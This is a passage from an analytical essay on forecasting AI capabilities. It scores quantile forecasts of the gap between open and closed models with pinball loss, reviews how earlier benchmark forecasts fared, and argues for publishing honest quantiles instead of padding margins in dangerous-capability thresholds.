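Lower scores are better. For the 90% quantile, each day the forecast is too low adds 0.9 to the score, and each day it is too high adds 0.1. This rewards honest forecasts because the expected score for quantile level $\tau$ is smallest when the chance of an outcome below the forecast $q$ is exactly $\tau$. Raising $q$ by a day lowers the score by $\tau$ if the outcome lies above it and raises the score by $1-\tau$ if the outcome lies below it, and these effects balance on average at that point.

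The methods' scores below are based on the actual advance of 131 days. Forecasts that repeat a gain have no spread, so their three quantiles are identical.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the gain from GLM-5.2 to K3 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 41.0 |
| Repeat the gain from K2.6 to K3 | 156 | 156 | 156 | 12.5 |
| Lag of four months | 38 | 99 | 154 | 9.2 |
| Lag plus one-month margin | 38 | 129 | 184 | 5.2 |
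| Lag plus three-month margin | 38 | 189 | 244 | 16.5 |

The forecast based on the plain lag did reasonably well, and the outcome fell inside its range. Adding a one-month margin improved the forecast, but with a three-month margin it did worse than a forecast that repeated Moonshot's last gain.

The success of the one-month margin proves little, because anyone who knows the outcome can find a margin that fits it, and one event can't establish which method is best. A fairer test would be to fix the rule first and then run it before each of the 23 releases that yaroslavvb lists as having beaten every earlier open model. Those releases aren't independent, but a good average score over 23 of them would be much harder to get by luck.

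#### One benchmark against the index

The same forecast would have failed badly for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro's reported gain over K3 was 53 points, compared with 11 on the Artificial Analysis index. The odds of success on Terminal-Bench rose about thirteenfold. Even allowing for the doubts about K3's score, the gain was probably more than twice that of the index. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot's own tests put K3.1 Pro above GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just below Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%), so it nearly matched the strongest closed models on that benchmark.

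If the forecast errors on ten tests are independent and each has a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging the tests reduces the standard deviation of the error to 6.3 points. A forecast for a single benchmark therefore needs a much wider interval than one for an index, and the index's interval is too narrow for someone worried about a particular skill.

### How published forecasts fared

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well the best AI agents would do in January 2026, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They first extended the trend in frontier models' ratings on the voting site Chatbot Arena (now Arena), then fitted a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores from those ratings. In tests on 38 older models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. Using the first principal component of several benchmarks instead of the ratings lowered the error to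 8.2 points, but fewer frontier models had the necessary scores.

For low elicitation, they ran 17 models in one simple harness, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high.

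The low forecast was too low, since Claude Opus 4 scored 66.7% in CAISI's November 2025 tests and even the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2%. CAISI's setup may have been somewhat better than Pimpale's, but it wasn't a specialised harness. The high forecast was probably a little too high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that month. The sigmoid also assumes that a perfect score is possible, which isn't true if some tasks have faulty checks.

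Both errors make sense if developers had trained models to do what special harnesses used to do for them. The forecasts implied a 33-point gap between ordinary and excellent elicitation in early 2026, but the true gap seems to have been much smaller. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative, and they were right about the lower forecast. For open models, scores still depended a good deal on who ran the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* gives Moonshot's reported score for K2 Thinking as 71.3%, which is 15 points higher than CAISI measured.

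The level of elicitation changed the forecast dates even more than the scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low. That 22-month difference is several times the usual lag between closed and open models. On the security benchmark Cybench, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%, which Pimpale and colleagues attribute to far less elicitation effort on that benchmark. A small gap between published low- and high-elicitation results may therefore only mean that few people have tried to improve elicitation.

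Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This record is a reason to adjust an expert's median upwards, but not to raise every forecast, since the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

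Asking a language model for the forecast is unlikely to help much yet. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, gave six models questions about 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. It also dated advances 9.5 months too late on average. Part of that error may come from the study's design, because the dated questions covered only advances that had already happened, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for failures and delays would give dates that look too late.

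### How wide the margin should be

Wide margins can make every release look dangerous. If a forecaster adds 30 points to every model's predicted score to allow for unknown methods, even a mediocre model will cross the threshold, and the forecast no longer helps anyone decide which models to hold back. Developers may then ignore it. There is also direct evidence against very large margins for models that have already had good post-training. METR's work raised GPT-4's score by only 8 points, and OpenAI's expensive worst-case training barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity.

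Underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is a much more serious error than overestimating them, because a developer can still publish a harmless model it delayed but can't recall a dangerous one it published. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. They add that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people run the weights on their own machines.

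Whether that reply holds depends on the numbers. Suppose that 5 of 100 planned releases would eventually prove dangerous. A narrow margin flags 15 models, including 4 of the 5. A wide one flags 60, including all 5. The wider margin catches one more dangerous model but adds 44 false alarms, so it is worth using only if one such release does more harm than 44 unnecessary delays. That is easily true of a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, but probably not of one that writes slightly better phishing emails, especially if similar weights are already available.

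Both sides have a point, and the way to satisfy both is to keep the forecast separate from the decision. If a forecaster inflates the median to be safe, nobody can tell how much of it is evidence and how much is caution, and the scores get worse, as the three-month margin did in the backtest. It is better to publish honest quantiles and let the cost of error determine which one to act on. If each point of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each point of overestimation costs $c_o$, the same reasoning as for pinball loss gives the best quantile to plan for:

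$$\tau=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, the best forecast to prepare for is the median. If underestimating is nine times as harmful, it is the 90% quantile, and if 99 times, the 99% quantile. In the July backtest, a government using the one-month margin and the nine-to-one ratio would have prepared for an open model 37 days behind the closed frontier at the end of November. The actual model was 90 days behind, so the government would have prepared for a stronger model than it got. This should happen nine times in ten if the forecaster's quantiles are accurate.
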